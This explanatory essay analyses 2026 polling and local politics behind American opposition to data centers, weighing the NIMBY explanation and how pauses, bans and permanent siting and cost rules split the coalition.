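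Some opponents were active long before the issue reached national politics. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, connects the November results to anger over utility costs and pollution and to years of work by Black environmental organizers. Their complaint is much like the one in rural Texas, that a company expects a community with little power to tolerate its pollution or drain on resources. But the history and remedies differ. Residents who already live beside a polluting plant need emissions limits, while a farming county may mainly want its fields to stay as they are.

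Distrust of technology companies appears in both parties. Brookings attributes part of the backlash to inequality, billionaires' closeness to political leaders, and the low taxes technology firms pay. It also argues that people who fear AI have almost no say over AI software, so they fight data centers, which need local permits.

The evidence for that last argument is mixed. Researchers at the University of Virginia ran an experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) reports that people weighed the pros and cons of the other facilities but judged data centers by their view of the whole AI industry. Annenberg's surveys suggest otherwise, because opposition to local data centers rose 12 points in four months while views of AI's effect on the country hardly changed. Heavy AI users were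 also about as opposed as people who never used it (60% compared with 64%), even though the heavy users were much less gloomy about AI in general.

Both findings could be right. A bad opinion of the AI industry may make people quicker to reject a data center than a warehouse, but it doesn't easily explain why so many more people rejected data centers in July than in March. News about bills, water and particular projects is a more likely cause of the increase.

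### Whether this is ordinary opposition to nearby building

People who object to new construction only because it is near them are often called NIMBYs, for "not in my backyard." Gallup uses the phrase to describe its own results. Brookings uses it too, citing a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which only 14% were willing to live close to a data center. Mehlman writes that for voters "it's the water bill, not the robots."

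The complaints about traffic, noise and lost farmland are ones that neighbors make about any large building. They would explain why the opposition crosses party lines, since these problems affect nearby Republicans and Democrats alike. Some people object only to local construction. At the end of August, nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed a data center in their community, while 51% thought that building new ones was bad for the country, according to YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026).

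But many people, 51%, see harm beyond their own neighborhood. Heatmap found that Americans were as likely to support a national moratorium as one in their own state. People who only wanted a data center built elsewhere would have little reason to support a national ban. Data centers are also less welcome than other unpopular kinds of development. In Gallup's March survey, 71% opposed a local data center and 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. Opposition to nuclear plants has never passed 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001. ITIF, a think tank that wants more data centers built, reported in August that they were Americans' least favored form of development.

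The advisory firm Milltown Partners found that only 8% of opponents live near a data center, which Fortune (2026) presented as a sign that the opposition had gone national. This popular statistic is weaker evidence against the NIMBY explanation than it looks, because few Americans of any opinion live near a data center and NIMBYs typically fight proposed buildings. The figure would be more informative if supporters were much more or less likely than opponents to live near one.

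The label fits part of the opposition, perhaps including most of the people who attend zoning hearings. Whether they are wrong is a separate question. A neighbor who would hear a generator every week has good reason to complain, and a town board is the right place to do it.

### From a pause to permanent rules

A pause is easy to agree on because it postpones the hard questions. *Data Center National Polling* (2026), a July survey of 2,202 registered voters by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, found that when asked to choose, 57% preferred "clear rules" and 23% preferred a moratorium on all new data centers. The wording favored the rules, which promised transparency, community input and protection against higher bills. Even so, the contrast with Heatmap's majority for a national pause suggests that many people support a pause mainly because nobody has offered them rules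 they trust.

The broadest agreement is on making companies pay. In Illinois, 96% of those polled wanted data centers to pay their fair share of water infrastructure costs. Early in the year, Third Way (2026), a center-left group that opposes bans, asked people which policies would reduce power costs. Making technology companies pay more for electricity tied for third, and banning new data centers ranked 15th. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that such promises can also weaken support for statewide moratoriums. Trump seems to have reached a similar conclusion. In October he urged developers to pay communities a "dividend," and wrote that unpopular projects had become "extremely popular" once the two sides reached a financial deal. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, since these must match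 what they tell Congress and regulators.

Agreement is harder to reach on rules about where data centers may go, as DeKalb County's commissioners found. In the Illinois poll, 56% of the Republicans who opposed a bill to regulate data centers said it was because they wanted no data centers built at all. The pollster interviewed few Republicans who opposed the bill, so the margin of error is large.

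The choice of power source could divide the coalition further. New York's bill would require data centers to run mostly on renewable power, which should please Democrats who worry about the climate. But Plymouth and Sioux counties in Iowa included batteries in their data center pauses, and Van Zandt County in Texas has tried to halt solar and wind farms altogether. People there might oppose both a data center and the solar farm built to power it. Using an on-site gas plant instead would lose the support of environmentalists.

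Permanent limits did not seem too divisive for voters in November, since 17 of the 27 measures they approved were full or partial bans and only three were moratoriums. But a ban is simple enough to put on a ballot, and its supporters don't have to agree on noise limits or distances. Grove City, Ohio, avoids the same problem by letting voters decide on each development that would use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day, so people with different objections can still vote the same way.

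Legislators have to agree on the details, and their parties may not stay united. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect the pressure to deliver results to divide Democrats, who won with many kinds of candidates and little consensus on AI. Texas will be an early test of whether the two parties can write rules together. Republicans still control the state Senate, where Charles Perry has filed his bill on water, noise and siting. Democrats won the governorship and a House majority, so no data center law can pass in 2027 without votes from both parties.
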